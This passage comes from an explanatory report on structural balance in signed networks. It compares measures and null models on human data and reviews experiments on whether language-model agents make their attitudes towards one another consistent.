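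In one example, Alice has heard that there will be a lockdown tomorrow. Bob expects transport to run normally. Charles doesn't expect a lockdown, but he believes that transport would stop if there were one. Alice tells them both her news. Bob accepts it at once. Charles doesn't accept it yet, but he no longer rules out a lockdown. He still rules out a lockdown with transport running, and when he tells Alice so, she concludes that transport will stop. She tells Bob, who tells Charles. All three now believe that there will be a lockdown without transport, although none of them believed that at the start.

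Schwind and colleagues proved that if the network is strongly connected, all agents reach a consensus after finitely many steps, regardless of the order in which they talk or how sceptical they are. In an earlier framework called belief revision games, where all agents update at once, beliefs could cycle forever.

A follow-up paper presented in 2026 at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems, examines which shared beliefs can emerge. According to AIhub's *How can we characterize consensus in a network of agents?* (2026), if all the starting beliefs can be true together, the only possible consensus combines them all. If they conflict, several outcomes may be possible, depending on who talks to whom first and how readily each agent changes its mind. Roughly, a belief can become the consensus if some agents' starting beliefs support it and an agent that rejects it can hear from a suitable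 group of supporters.

Someone who knows the network and the starting beliefs can check in advance whether a false claim could prevail. In the worst case, this check is no harder than working out what a single agent will believe after a series of messages. But AIhub cautions that the results are guaranteed only for the model and don't predict what real communities will do.

The guarantee also depends on every agent eventually accepting a message it hears often enough, so no agent can have enemies whose messages it always rejects. *Coherent belief and opinion propagation produces more echo chambers* (2026) adds that agents in belief revision games cannot change the network either. If an agent could stop listening to a colleague, it might cut the path on which consensus depends.

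### Do people move away from the opinions of those they dislike?

Altafini's rule and the repulsion rule both assume that hostility drives opinions apart. According to Wang and colleagues, the psychologist Robert Abelson argued in 1967 that trying to persuade someone can sometimes push that person's opinion further away, which is known as the boomerang effect. But an occasional effect doesn't show that enemies generally push each other's opinions apart.

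Some evidence that people move away from their opponents' views comes from a field experiment by Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*. They paid American Twitter users to follow, for a month, an automated account that shared messages from the other political side. Republicans became more conservative. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but that change was not statistically significant. The experiment didn't separate the effect of disliking the senders from the effect of the messages.

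Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016) tested the assumption more directly in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*. In two experiments, neither disliking someone nor disagreeing strongly with them made people move away from that person's opinion. People moved further towards others whose opinions differed more from their own, which also counts against a sharp limit like Deffuant's. Dislike created in an experiment may be weaker than a long-standing feud, so the result doesn't rule out repulsion between real enemies.

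Polarised groups don't prove that enemies push each other's opinions apart, because models without this repulsion produce them too. In Parravano and colleagues' model, agents ignore their enemies and still form two camps with opposing views. Parravano and colleagues also cite a theory by Mäs and Flache in which groups become polarised even though people only influence one another positively. Disagreement can also end relationships. Wang and colleagues cite studies of people cutting ties on Facebook and Twitter over differences of opinion. So when enemies disagree, the disagreement may have caused the enmity.

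On this evidence, ignoring enemies seems a safer default assumption for people than moving to the opposite of their views. The choice changes the outcome for the three agents who start at 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6. If enemies ignore each other and only agents 2 and 3 are hostile, all three agree on 0.6, because agent 1 still connects them. If agent 3 is hostile to both of the others, those two also meet at 0.6, which happens to be where agent 3 already is. Under Altafini's rule, all three opinions go to 0 in the first case, and agent 3 ends up with the opposite opinion to the other two in the second. Language-model agents may follow neither human pattern, so the experiments on their opinions have to test this separately.

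## How is a split measured, and do human networks show one?

Real groups almost never have perfect structural balance, so researchers measure how close they come. The two main measures are the share of balanced triads and the frustration index, which is the smallest number of ties whose sign must change to balance the network. The same group can seem much more balanced by one measure than by the other.

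### Two measures on one network

Take five agents: a planner, a coder, a writer, a tester and a reviewer. The planner is friendly with the coder, the writer and the tester, and the tester is also friendly with the reviewer. The other six pairs are hostile. These are the group's ten triads:

| Kind of triad | Members | Balanced? |
|---|---|---|
| Two friends with a shared enemy | planner, coder, reviewer; planner, writer, reviewer; coder, tester, reviewer; writer, tester, reviewer | yes |
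| One agent whose two friends are hostile | planner, coder, writer; planner, coder, tester; planner, writer, tester; planner, tester, reviewer | no |
| Three mutual enemies | coder, writer, tester; coder, writer, reviewer | no, except under weak balance |

The share of balanced triads is therefore 40%, or 60% under weak balance.

The frustration index is 2. If the tie between the coder and the writer turns positive and the tie between the planner and the tester turns negative, the group splits cleanly into two camps, with the planner, coder and writer in one and the tester and reviewer in the other. One change is not enough, because the planner-coder-writer and planner-tester-reviewer triads are both unbalanced and share no tie.

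So eight of the ten ties fit a two-camp split, but only four of the ten triads are balanced, because each misfit tie unbalances three triads. If the planner were instead friends with everyone and the coder and writer also got on, the index would still be 2, but only four triads would be unbalanced. Vaccario and colleagues give an extreme case, in which six triads share a single hostile tie and all the other ties are friendly. Every triad is unbalanced, but making the hostile tie friendly would balance them all.

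The better measure depends on the question. Counting unbalanced triads captures tension that agents can notice themselves, while the frustration index measures the distance to the nearest balanced state, which agents making local repairs may never reach. The index is also much harder to calculate, because the number of ways to divide a group into two sides doubles with each extra agent. Vaccario and colleagues report that exact methods now work on networks of up to about 100,000 ties.

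Counting triads can also miss imbalance when many ties are absent. The ring of four agents from the first section, with one hostile tie, has no triads, but its frustration index is 1. Some measures therefore include longer loops. A widely used one by Estrada and Benzi counts every route that returns to its starting point and gives shorter routes more weight. It is quick to compute, but it includes routes that go back the way they came, which always count as balanced. This raises the score, so a network consisting of one unbalanced triad scores 0.69 on a scale where 1 means perfect balance.

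None of these measures can distinguish a split group from an all-friendly one, because both can be perfectly balanced. Detecting a split also requires looking at the hostile ties. Vaccario and colleagues describe a method by Aref and colleagues that finds the best division into two camps. It then calculates the share of ties within camps that are friendly (three of four in the example) and the share between camps that are hostile (five of six). Górski and colleagues instead count the triads with two or three hostile ties, which make up six of the ten triads in the example and none in an all-friendly group.

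### Why a raw score means little

Suppose 90% of ties are friendly and the signs are independent of one another. A triad then has three friendly ties with probability 0.9³, or 72.9%, and exactly one friendly tie with probability 3 × 0.9 × 0.1², or 2.7%. About 76% of triads are balanced, although no agent has considered a third party. In general, if f is the share of friendly ties, the share of triads balanced by chance is

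(1 + (2f − 1)³) / 2.

The frustration index needs a baseline too. It cannot exceed the number of hostile ties, because making them all friendly would balance the network, so a mostly friendly group always has a low index. A small group can also look split into two camps by chance. If coin tosses set the signs of the ten ties among five agents, the index averages about 2.2 and is 2 or lower 64% of the time. The example group, where eight of ten ties fit a split, has an index of 2, so it is no more divided than a typical random group.

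### Three ways to define chance

Researchers usually compare a real network with a null model, a collection of random networks that share some of its features, as Pham and colleagues did when they shuffled the signs in the Pardus data. The result depends heavily on which features the random networks keep:

- Shuffling signs keeps who has a tie with whom and deals out the same number of friendly and hostile signs at random.
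- Shuffling ties changes who has a tie with whom.
- Keeping each agent's own counts leaves the ties in place and preserves, at least on average, how many friends and enemies each agent has.

Comparing real networks with random ones can be useless for testing structural balance if the ties themselves are shuffled. In *Testing structural balance theories in heterogeneous signed networks*, Gallo, Garlaschelli and colleagues (2023) found that when they randomised the ties completely, practically every kind of triad was far more common in the real networks than in the random ones. People's contacts tend to know one another, so real networks contain many more triads, whatever their signs.

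The choice between the other two matters because some agents are more quarrelsome than others. Suppose that in a group of ten, three agents are hostile to everyone, including each other, and the other seven are all friends.

| Triad | Actual number | Expected after shuffling signs | Expected when keeping own counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + + | 35 | 11.2 | 35 |
| + − − | 63 | 49.0 | 63 |
| + + − | 0 | 42.6 | 0 |
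| − − − | 22 | 17.1 | 22 |

Once we know how many enemies each agent has, the triads add no information about the group. Three agents have nine enemies each and the other seven have three each, and only one arrangement of ties produces those counts. Compared with shuffled signs, that arrangement looks like a clear example of weak balance, because the only kind of triad it has fewer of is the one with a single hostile tie.

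Hao and Kovács (2023) show in *Proper network randomization is key to assessing social balance* that the method of randomization can change which form of balance the data support. They analysed Slashdot, a technology news site where users can mark one another as friends or foes. When they shuffled the signs of the ties, only triads with one hostile tie were rarer than expected, which supports weak balance. When they kept each user's numbers of friendly and hostile ties fixed, triads of three mutual enemies were also much rarer than expected, which supports structural balance in its original, strong form.

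They had good reason to prefer the second result. They also built an artificial network with exactly two camps, with only friendly ties within each camp and only hostile ties between them. Shuffling the signs of the ties failed to identify this network as strongly balanced, but keeping each member's number of friendly and hostile ties succeeded. Still, the more of a network a null model preserves, the more of a real split it can hide. If a group splits nine against one, the split consists of the outcast's nine hostile ties, so comparing the group with a null model that preserves those ties will show nothing unusual.

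### Friends and enemies online

Some of the best human data come from Pardus, the online game discussed earlier. *Multirelational organization of large-scale social networks in an online world* (Szell, Lambiotte and Thurner, 2010) examined the records of about 300,000 players. Only a small minority used the game's friend and enemy lists. Friend markings connected 4,313 players, and enemy markings connected 2,906. Compared with 1,000 random shuffles of the signs, the network had the same excess of balanced triads that Pham and colleagues later reported.

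However, the test treats every tie as mutual, and players returned only 11% of enemy markings, compared with 68% of friend markings. So in most pairs that the test counts as mutual enemies, only one player had marked the other as an enemy. Szell and colleagues suggest that some players ignored an enemy's marking to show contempt.

Gallo and colleagues tested data from the game against chance, preserving each player's own counts. The differences from chance shrank, so some of the apparent balance had come from differences in how quarrelsome players are. But both kinds of balanced triad were still much more common than expected, and both kinds of unbalanced triad were rarer, so differences between players cannot explain all the balance.

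Trust networks on websites support the same conclusion, though the raw scores would be hard to interpret. The network sizes and shares of friendly ties below come from Hao and Kovács, and the last column is calculated using the formula above.

| Network | Members | Ties | Friendly | Triads balanced by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slashdot | 82,052 | 498,527 | 76% | 57% |
| Epinions, a product-review site | 119,070 | 701,569 | 83% | 65% |
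| Bitcoin Alpha, a trading platform | 3,766 | 13,872 | 92% | 79% |
| US House of Representatives, 2005 | 219 | 520 | 80% | 60% |

In all four networks, shuffling the signs favoured weak balance, while keeping each member's own counts of positive and negative ties favoured strong balance. Gallo and colleagues found much the same reversal across their other social networks, including New Guinean tribes, novices in a monastery and the US Senate. They also tested networks of genes that activate or suppress one another, where balance is not expected, and found more unbalanced triads than chance would produce, so the method does not always find balance.

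An earlier study by Leskovec and colleagues (2010) is often cited as evidence for weak balance. According to Vaccario and colleagues, it compared three online networks with versions of the same networks whose signs had been shuffled. In Epinions and in votes on Wikipedia administrators, only triads with exactly one hostile tie were rarer than expected. In Slashdot, every kind of triad containing a hostile tie was rarer than expected.

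Hao and Kovács also shuffled signs on Slashdot, but reached the opposite conclusion from Leskovec and colleagues on two of the four kinds of triad. Vaccario and colleagues traced the disagreement to how the two teams counted triads. If two users had marked each other, Leskovec and colleagues counted each triad containing that pair once for each marking, for a total of 1,508,105. Merging the two markings into one tie reduces the total to 579,565. A triad of three mutual friends therefore counted eight times under the first method and once under the second.

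### Alliances and hostility between states

States are a harder test because they are few, their relations change over time, and most pairs are neither allied nor in conflict. Gallo and colleagues used 13 snapshots covering 1946 to 1997, in which about 88% of ties were friendly, so about 72% of triads would be balanced by chance. When their null model kept each state's numbers of friendly and hostile ties, the kinds of triad generally deviated from chance in the directions that strong balance predicts, but only slightly. The only clearly significant result was an excess of all-friendly triads, and it appeared only when the null model also randomised who had ties with whom.

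Their data may also favour balance because of how friendly and hostile ties were defined. Two countries could count as friendly because they belonged to the same intergovernmental organisation, and as hostile because they belonged to different ones. Any three members of the same organisation then form an all-friendly triad, whether or not they take one another's friends and enemies into account.

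Even the number of camps depends on the null model. Gallo and colleagues looked for the best division of the states into two to ten camps and measured the share of ties that didn't fit. When the null model kept each state's own counts of friendly and hostile ties, two camps fitted best. When it used a single friendliness level for all states, the number of camps made little difference, though the best fit always had more than two.

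Longer records do not show a steady increase in balance. Vaccario and colleagues report that imbalance among states rose and fell between 1946 and 1999, although the system stayed closer to balance than networks with shuffled signs. For alliances and rivalries from 1816 to 2009, the evidence for balance is stronger before 1867 and after 1942 than in between.

How individual triads form and change is more informative about the models. Balanced triads of states last longer than unbalanced ones, particularly since the Second World War, and newly completed triads tend to be balanced. But unbalanced triads show little systematic tendency to dissolve or become balanced. That fits poorly with the repair rules described earlier, in which agents keep changing unbalanced triads until none remain. States may instead avoid creating unbalanced triads but tolerate existing ones.

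Vaccario and colleagues conclude that, across the fields they reviewed, the evidence is strongest for the stability of local triads and weakest for balance in whole systems. The clearest human examples of splits come from small groups and legislatures. Repeated surveys in classrooms, religious communities and sports organisations show tendencies towards balance and factions, and the US Congress became steadily more polarised between 1979 and 2016 by several measures. However, researchers inferred the ties in Congress from behaviour such as sponsoring the same bills, so a "hostile" tie may mean only that two members rarely worked together.

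### Following balance over time

A network observed once can't show which process produced it. Hao and Kovács propose a version of the influence rule but acknowledge that testing it requires following the ties as they change.

Comparing raw balance scores from different dates can mislead because the share of triads that would be balanced by chance changes with the share of friendly ties. In the game data that Gallo and colleagues used, the share of friendly ties fell from about 98% to about 60% over ten snapshots. The share of triads balanced by chance would therefore have fallen from 94% to 50%, even if players' attention to third parties had never changed.

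Sparse data are another problem. Suppose the coder and tester work together only in week 1, the tester and planner only in week 2, and the planner and coder only in week 3, all on good terms. No single week contains a complete triad, so weekly counts would miss it. Shang, Zhang and Tang (2026), in *Inference for Balance in Dynamic Signed Networks*, solve this by averaging each tie over time before looking at triads:

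1. Score each tie in each snapshot as +1, −1 or, if absent, 0.
2. For the date of interest, take a weighted average of each tie's scores, giving nearby snapshots more weight.
3. Multiply the three averages in every possible triad, then average the products over all triads.

With equal weights, each tie in the example averages 1/3, and the triad contributes 1/27, which is positive, so the triad leans towards balance. Shang and colleagues derive confidence intervals and show that averaging the ties first reduces noise more than counting triads in each snapshot and then averaging the counts.

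The method assumes that relationships change gradually. If a friendship turns hostile halfway through the period, its average may be close to zero, so a sudden split would look like a slow decline. A wider averaging window reduces noise but blurs sudden changes more. Shang and colleagues choose the width by leaving out a snapshot and checking how well the neighbouring ones predict it.

The score also depends on how many ties there are and what share of them are friendly. If half the ties disappear at random, it falls to about an eighth of its previous value, because each product needs three ties. If most ties are friendly, it is positive even when the signs are independent. So although the method is useful for estimating change and uncertainty, a null model is still necessary to show that agents favour consistency.

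### What a study of AI agents would have to log

To apply these measures to software agents, researchers would need each agent's rating of every other agent, with the two ratings in each pair recorded separately. Averaging them too early would hide one-sided hostility, which was the usual kind in Pardus. A log of which agents agree on an issue would not be a substitute, because it records their opinions on the issue rather than their attitudes toward one another.

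Researchers should log hostile, neutral and missing ratings separately. If agents give scores from 1 to 10, the researchers should decide before the experiment which scores count as friendly, since moving the cut-off changes the share of friendly ties and therefore the chance baseline. Asking for the same rating more than once would also help, because a language model may answer differently each time. Vaccario and colleagues describe work showing that treating noisy signs as exact can make a network appear to have more hostile camps than it does.

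Each rating also needs a timestamp and a record of what the agent had seen, including its own encounters, other agents' ratings, and any messages about third parties. Without these, we can't tell whether the coder turned against the tester because a friend did or because the tester broke the coder's scripts.

A null model is less useful for small groups. Ten agents form 120 triads, but these share only 45 ties, so they are not independent observations. A null model that keeps each agent's counts may also allow only a few patterns, or just one, as with the three quarrelsome agents. Researchers would therefore need many separate runs.

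Software agents allow a better comparison than shuffled signs. Researchers can run the same group again on the same tasks while hiding from each agent how the others rate and treat one another. If triads are just as balanced in those runs, attention to third parties probably isn't the cause of the balance.

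## Do language-model agents make their attitudes consistent?

Some language-model agents end up with consistent attitudes under some conditions, but no experiment has shown that a pull towards consistency is the cause. In the most direct test, from 2024, between 0% and 100% of three-agent groups ended up consistent, or "balanced", depending on the model, the information in the prompt, and whether the prompt used the word "relationship", "appraisal" or "opinion". A 2026 reproduction reported much less balance when agents had to work out from conversation who liked whom. Both results are hard to interpret, partly because agents that are friendly to everyone also form balanced groups.

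### Three agents and 64 starting patterns

Cisneros-Velarde (2024), in *Large Language Models can Achieve Social Balance*, tested three models that are now well out of date: Llama 3 70B and the smaller Llama 3 8B, both from Meta, and a 7-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral. All the agents in a group ran on the same model. They had no personality, no task and no memory of earlier rounds. Each run went like this:

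1. Each of the three agents starts with a positive or negative attitude towards each of the other two. That makes six one-way attitudes and 64 possible starting patterns.
2. To update one attitude, an agent receives a short prompt containing the current signs of three attitudes. It answers whether its new attitude will be positive or negative and then explains why.
3. All the agents update all their attitudes at the same time, and this happens ten times.

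The prompts described one agent's attitude toward another as a relationship, an appraisal or an opinion. Each of these three wordings had two prompts, labelled homophily and influence, which made six settings. Each setting had 640 runs, ten from every starting pattern.

A group counted as balanced only if the two attitudes in every pair matched, none was neutral, and the signs formed a weakly balanced triad. Five of the 64 patterns meet these conditions: three friends, three mutual enemies, and the three patterns in which two friends share an enemy.

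The two prompts give the agent different information. Suppose the coder is revising its attitude towards the tester, and the reviewer is the third agent. The homophily prompt shows the coder its current attitude towards the tester, along with its own and the tester's attitudes towards the reviewer. The mathematical homophily rule uses the same information, except for the coder's current attitude towards the tester.

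The influence prompt differs more from the mathematical rule it is named after. Cisneros-Velarde defines influence as showing the coder the tester's attitude towards the coder instead of the coder's attitude towards the tester. But the prompt printed in the paper's appendix contains the coder's attitude towards the tester, the tester's towards the reviewer, and the reviewer's towards the coder. The agents' sample answers refer to these three attitudes, so they probably received this prompt. The mathematical influence rule relies on the reviewer's attitude towards the tester, which this prompt omits, so the "influence" results don't test that rule.

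### How many groups became balanced

The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in balance.

| Wording and prompt | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship, homophily | 76.56 | 5.63 | refused to answer |
| Relationship, influence | 87.50 | 25.62 | 9.38 |
| Appraisal, homophily | 100.00 | 44.22 | 23.44 |
| Appraisal, influence | 54.69 | 0.00 | 7.81 |
| Opinion, homophily | 18.75 | 98.44 | 10.94 |
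| Opinion, influence | 26.88 | 56.25 | 7.81 |

Five of the 64 starting patterns are already balanced, so agents that never changed their attitudes would score 7.8%, as would agents that answered by tossing a coin. Llama 3 70B beat this baseline in every setting. Llama 3 8B fell below it in two, so its updates there broke balance more often than they created it.

Mistral scored 7.81% in two settings, and its balanced groups in those settings were spread evenly over the five patterns. This would happen if the five balanced starts stayed unchanged and no other group became balanced. Across Mistral's five settings, 84% of the groups that started balanced had exactly the same attitudes after ten updates. If those runs are typical, at most about 6% of its unbalanced starts became balanced.

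The effective sample in each setting is also closer to 64 runs than to 640. Each of the 64 starting patterns was run ten times, but Cisneros-Velarde set the language models' temperature to zero, which makes their answers to the same prompt nearly identical. In 13 of the 17 settings with results, the percentage is a multiple of 1/64, as it would be if all ten runs from each starting pattern ended the same way.

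The effect of wording is the strongest reason to doubt a general tendency towards balance. Replacing "appraisal" with "opinion" in the homophily prompt cut Llama 3 70B's score from 100% to 18.75% and raised Llama 3 8B's from 44% to 98%. The two words mean nearly the same thing here, and the logic of the triad does not change. Part of the gap may come from scoring, because a group with even one neutral attitude at the end couldn't count as balanced. But if a model had a general tendency to make attitudes consistent, its results should not depend this much on what the prompt calls them.

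### What else could produce balance

Agents that ignore third parties can still end up with balanced attitudes, for example by always giving the same answer. The table compares such agents with ones that follow the logic of each prompt exactly and ignore their own current attitude. The figures cover all 64 starting patterns and follow from the rules alone.

| What every agent does | Balanced groups | All-friendly groups |
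|---|---|---|
| Never changes, or tosses a coin | 7.8% | 1.6% |
| Always answers "positive" | 100% | 100% |
| Always answers "negative" | 100% | 0% |
| Follows the homophily prompt exactly | 100% | 25% |
| Follows the influence prompt exactly | 25% | 6.3% |

Homophily works perfectly here because the coder and the tester both compare the same two attitudes towards the reviewer. They reach the same answer, so all attitudes are mutual after one update, and the second update balances the triad. The influence prompt does much worse because it connects the attitudes that run one way round the triad (coder to tester, tester to reviewer, reviewer to coder) only to each other. Those that run the other way settle separately, and the two sets match only a quarter of the time.

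Whether balanced groups are all-friendly or split two against one is more informative than how many groups are balanced. Agents that followed the homophily prompt exactly would leave three quarters of groups split two against one. But Cisneros-Velarde found that the Llama models' balanced groups were overwhelmingly all-friendly, and he suggests that the models' safety training made them more positive. Llama 3 70B's 87.5% with the "relationship" influence prompt is also far above the 25% that strict rule-following would produce. General friendliness probably explains much of both results.

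With "opinion" and homophily, only 18.75% of Llama 3 70B's groups were balanced, but those groups were spread evenly over the all-friendly arrangement and the three possible two-against-one splits, as the rule predicts. Llama 3 70B never ended with three mutual enemies in any setting. Mistral produced more groups of three mutual enemies than either Llama model. Llama 3 8B produced both strict and weak balance.

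Most groups also stopped changing, whether or not they were balanced. Cisneros-Velarde found that no sign changed during the last five updates in 92% of Llama 3 70B's runs, 50% of Llama 3 8B's and nearly 100% of Mistral's. Only 61% of Llama 3 70B's runs ended balanced, so at least 31% had settled into an unbalanced arrangement, as had at least 87% of Mistral's. These groups resemble the jammed states of the mathematical models, but here only the language model's own answers prevent a change.

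Balance was not very stable, either. When agents started out balanced, they kept all their attitudes through ten updates in only 47% of cases with Llama 3 70B and 17% with Llama 3 8B. In some of the other cases, they may have moved from one balanced pattern to another, for example from being split into factions to all being friendly.

### Six and ten agents

Cisneros-Velarde also ran groups of six and ten agents, with ten random starts in each setting. The prompt now described every triad containing the two agents in question, so an agent in a group of ten had to consider eight third parties at once.

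Llama 3 70B, the most successful model in groups of three, reached balance in only 10 of 60 runs with six agents and 2 of 60 with ten. The smaller Llama model balanced all ten groups of six and all ten groups of ten with "relationship" and homophily, though it had balanced only 5.63% of groups of three in that setting. With "opinion" and influence, it balanced none of the groups of six and all the groups of ten. Mistral often balanced more groups than either Llama model when the prompt used "appraisal" or "opinion". With "appraisal" and homophily, for example, it balanced nine of its ten groups of six.

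Random attitudes can't explain these successes. Six agents have 30 one-way attitudes, and only about 1 in 5 million possible patterns is weakly balanced. But a general tendency to dislike other agents could explain them. Cisneros-Velarde notes that attitudes were more negative in the larger groups, and almost all the successes were cases of weak balance. A group is weakly balanced if everyone dislikes everyone or if it has several rival camps. Only rival camps would show agents forming factions, and the counts of successes don't distinguish between these two outcomes.

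### What the agents said about their choices

The agents rarely mentioned the theory in their explanations. Of 230,400 answers from Llama 3 70B in groups of three, none contained the phrase "structural balance" and three contained "social balance". The word "dissonance", which refers to the discomfort that Heider's successors expected inconsistent attitudes to cause, was more common, appearing in 13.8% of Llama 3 70B's answers with "appraisal" and homophily, the setting in which every group became balanced. But it never appeared in the two "relationship" settings, where more than three quarters of the same model's groups became balanced.

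When Llama 3 70B did mention dissonance, its answer usually fitted the theory. In one case, an agent turned against another for disliking someone who liked the first agent. The three answers that named social balance theory misapplied it. Each cited the theory as a reason to stop liking someone who disliked the agent's enemy, although under structural balance a shared enemy is a reason to stay friends.

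None of these explanations can show why the agents answered as they did. The prompt asked for the sign before the explanation, and a language model writes its output in order, so the explanation could not have affected the choice of sign.

### When agents have to find out who likes whom

Language models are trained on text about structural balance, so an agent might recognise the experiment and produce the result that the theory predicts. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) treats this as a widespread problem. It audits 576 language-model simulations of social behaviour, reported in 350 papers. The six requirements in its name are varied agent profiles, real interaction, memory, minimal control (prompts that don't dictate the outcome), unawareness of what is being studied, and realism (comparison with human data). Only 14 simulations met all six.

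To test whether models were unaware of what a study was investigating, the auditors gave each study's instructions to six models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked them to name the phenomenon. The models were right 65.2% of the time, and all six recognised Cisneros-Velarde's experiment. In an earlier check, older models were right 50.8% of the time. The auditors take the increase as a sign that the problem grows as models become more capable, but the earlier check covered only 39 papers, so the difference may partly reflect which studies were included.

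This kind of test shows that a model can identify an experiment when asked, but it doesn't show that the model does so while taking part in one. The six models also didn't include Llama 3 70B, whose behaviour is in question.

*The PIMMUR Principles* also reports a reproduction of the balance experiment. It again used Llama 3 70B, with 64 starting patterns and ten runs of each, but changed three things:

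- Each agent had a name, a set of personality traits and its own developing picture of the others.
- Agents talked with one another and had to infer who got on with whom, instead of reading it in the prompt.
- Agents wrote a free description of their attitudes. A program called VADER, which rates how positive or negative a text's wording is, then turned each description into a plus or minus.

The paper reports that the share of balanced groups fell from 60.7% to 34.4%. When the explicit prompt made the purpose obvious, agents often invoked Heider's theory in their reasoning. In the new version, an agent with two friends who were enemies typically remarked on the inconsistency but stayed friends with both, which is the study's best evidence against a drive for consistency.

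The claim that agents often invoked the theory is hard to reconcile with Cisneros-Velarde's search of 230,400 answers from the same model, which found three mentions of "social balance". The search would have missed an answer that named only Heider, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The reproduction also tried to separate the effects of the changes, which the paper describes adding one after another. Interaction alone made almost no difference. The reported drop in the balanced share was 14 percentage points for varied profiles and 26 for unawareness. Since the whole drop was only about 26 points, that figure is probably the combined effect of all the changes, with unawareness contributing the last 12.

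Even those 12 points don't isolate the effect of hiding the purpose. According to the paper's methods, the unawareness change replaced the statements about who liked whom with group conversation. That makes the theory harder to recognise, but it also removes information that agents need to be consistent. An agent that was strongly inclined towards a balanced triad would still fail if it misjudged how the other two got on. A cleaner test would keep the explicit facts and disguise the theory, for example by burying the facts in a long project log.

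### Is the fall from 60.7% real?

The 60.7% figure does not fit the described methods. They specify 640 runs with the homophily prompt, and the printed prompt uses the word "opinion". Cisneros-Velarde's score for Llama 3 70B in that setting was 18.75%. The exact figure given, 60.73%, also cannot be a share of 640 runs, because 388 balanced runs would give 60.63% and 389 would give 60.78%. But it is exactly the average of Cisneros-Velarde's six scores for Llama 3 70B.

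The baseline therefore seems to be an average over all three wordings and both prompts, while the new version is closest to just one of those six settings. Compared with that setting alone, balance would have risen from 18.75% to 34.4%. The separate tests give some support to the paper's conclusion, because the version with only the interaction change reportedly scored about as high as the baseline. If so, balance did fall as the other changes were added, but the size of the drop and which change caused it remain uncertain.

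The scoring method might also have lowered the new figure. In the original version, agents answered "positive" or "negative" directly. In the new one, VADER classified six descriptions per group, and a group could count as balanced only if all six signs fitted a balanced pattern. If every agent liked every other but VADER misclassified each description 16% of the time, only about 35% of groups would count as balanced. Mildly critical descriptions of a friend could easily cause such errors.

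Chance could produce the same percentage without any errors. The earlier formula for balance by chance assumed mutual attitudes, and one-way attitudes make balance rarer because each pair also has to match. If each of the six attitudes is independently positive with some fixed probability, the results are:

| Share of attitudes that are positive | Groups balanced by chance |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8% |
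| 70% | 13% |
| 80% | 27% |
| 84% | 35% |
| 92% | 61% |

The reproduction found that agents became markedly friendlier in the new version. Chance alone would explain the 34.4% if about 84% of their attitudes were positive, and the 60.7% if 92% were.

### A tendency or a remembered theory?

*The PIMMUR Principles* concludes that language models have no inherent tendency toward structural balance, but produce it when a prompt supplies the theory as a template. The evidence for this is thin, though it may be true. If Llama 3 70B was reciting the theory, its score should have been similar for "opinion" and "appraisal", but it depended heavily on the word. The model almost never named the theory, and applied it backwards when it did. A model could absorb the pattern from its training data without being able to name it, but then it's unclear how recall would differ from an inherent tendency.

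The opposite reading, that language models tend towards balance, is also hard to reconcile with the same swings between wordings, and with the drop in Llama 3 70B's success in larger groups. On a third reading, which seems to fit more of the results, each model has a default level of friendliness that depends on the wording, and third parties also have some influence on its attitudes. No theory of balance is needed to explain the default friendliness.

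A small set of prompts from the original experiment could settle much of this. An update prompt for three agents contains three signs and the numbers of two other agents. Leaving neutral attitudes aside, that makes 8 combinations of signs and 6 of numbers, or 48 different prompts per setting. At temperature zero, the model's answers to those prompts determine almost everything that happens in the 640 runs. Comparing prompts that differ only in the tester's attitude toward the reviewer would show whether that attitude changes the coder's answer.

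Why agents make their attitudes consistent may matter less to people who build agents than to social scientists. Cisneros-Velarde defends his explicit prompts partly on the practical ground that a developer could use a language model to classify incoming messages as friendly or hostile and show agents only the resulting signs. Agents that share a ratings board would see much the same thing. Even if they make those ratings consistent because the prompt resembles a textbook, the developer still gets consistent ratings. *The PIMMUR Principles* limits its criticism to studies that make claims about human society, and exempts those that only examine how a group of machines behaves. It counts Cisneros-Velarde's paper among the first kind, although the paper's main claims are about language models.

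This answer applies only to agents that see such ratings. Agents that know one another only from chat are closer to those in the reproduction, where balance was less common and many agents kept both friends. Developers also can't assume that a result from one prompt will hold for another, because a single word could change it.

Explicit attitudes affect what agents do. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) added statements about who was on good or bad terms to agents' instructions. In one task, three agents shared a fishing ground that would collapse if overfished. The researchers tested four models with three kinds of relation (attitude, trust and influence). In 10 of the 12 combinations, groups whose ties were all positive managed the stock clearly better than groups whose ties were all negative. Even stating that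 all relations were neutral changed the results compared with saying nothing. But the ties were mutual and fixed, so agents could not make them consistent.

### Newer models

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have repeated Cisneros-Velarde's experiment with current models. The PIMMUR audit used 2026 models only to identify and judge studies, and the reproduction again used Llama 3 70B.

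Qi, Zhang and Yoon (2026) provide the closest substitute in *Agent Sociodrama*. They ran groups of five agents through nine rounds of conversation in five scenarios, using six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.20 and DeepSeek V4-Flash. Each agent had a fixed persona and a favourability score from −1 to 1 for every other agent. The table gives end-of-run averages over all six models.

| Scenario | Average favourability | Balanced triads |
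|---|---|---|
| Hospital ethics review | 0.75 | 100% |
| Inheritance dispute in a tavern | 0.55 | 95.7% |
| Adventurers' quest | 0.49 | 78.7% |
| Solar-farm negotiation | 0.43 | 78.7% |
| Standoff over a demolition | 0.23 | 71.7% |

These high scores may be due to chance. The share of balanced triads falls as the agents become less friendly, as it would by chance if most ties stayed positive. If each pair counts as a single tie and about 88% of ties are friendly, chance alone would produce the lowest score. The number of friendly ties can't be worked out from average favourability, so the size of any excess over chance is unknown.

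The agents also didn't update their own attitudes. After each round, GPT-4o revised every score based on the agent's personality, its existing relationship and the events it had seen. The balance may therefore reflect how GPT-4o judges relationships to develop as much as how the newer models behave. Thirteen human raters often disagreed about whether a relationship had improved or worsened. Where at least seven agreed, GPT-4o matched them 76% of the time.

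The scenarios supplied the starting relationships, and the demolition standoff was written around opposing factions, so a split there could come from the script. In the tavern dispute, where the models can be compared directly, four of the six ended with every triad balanced, while DeepSeek V4-Flash ended with 94% balanced and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with 80%. Each figure comes from only five conversations with ten overlapping triads each, so the differences between models may not be meaningful.

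## What makes language-model agents side with a group?

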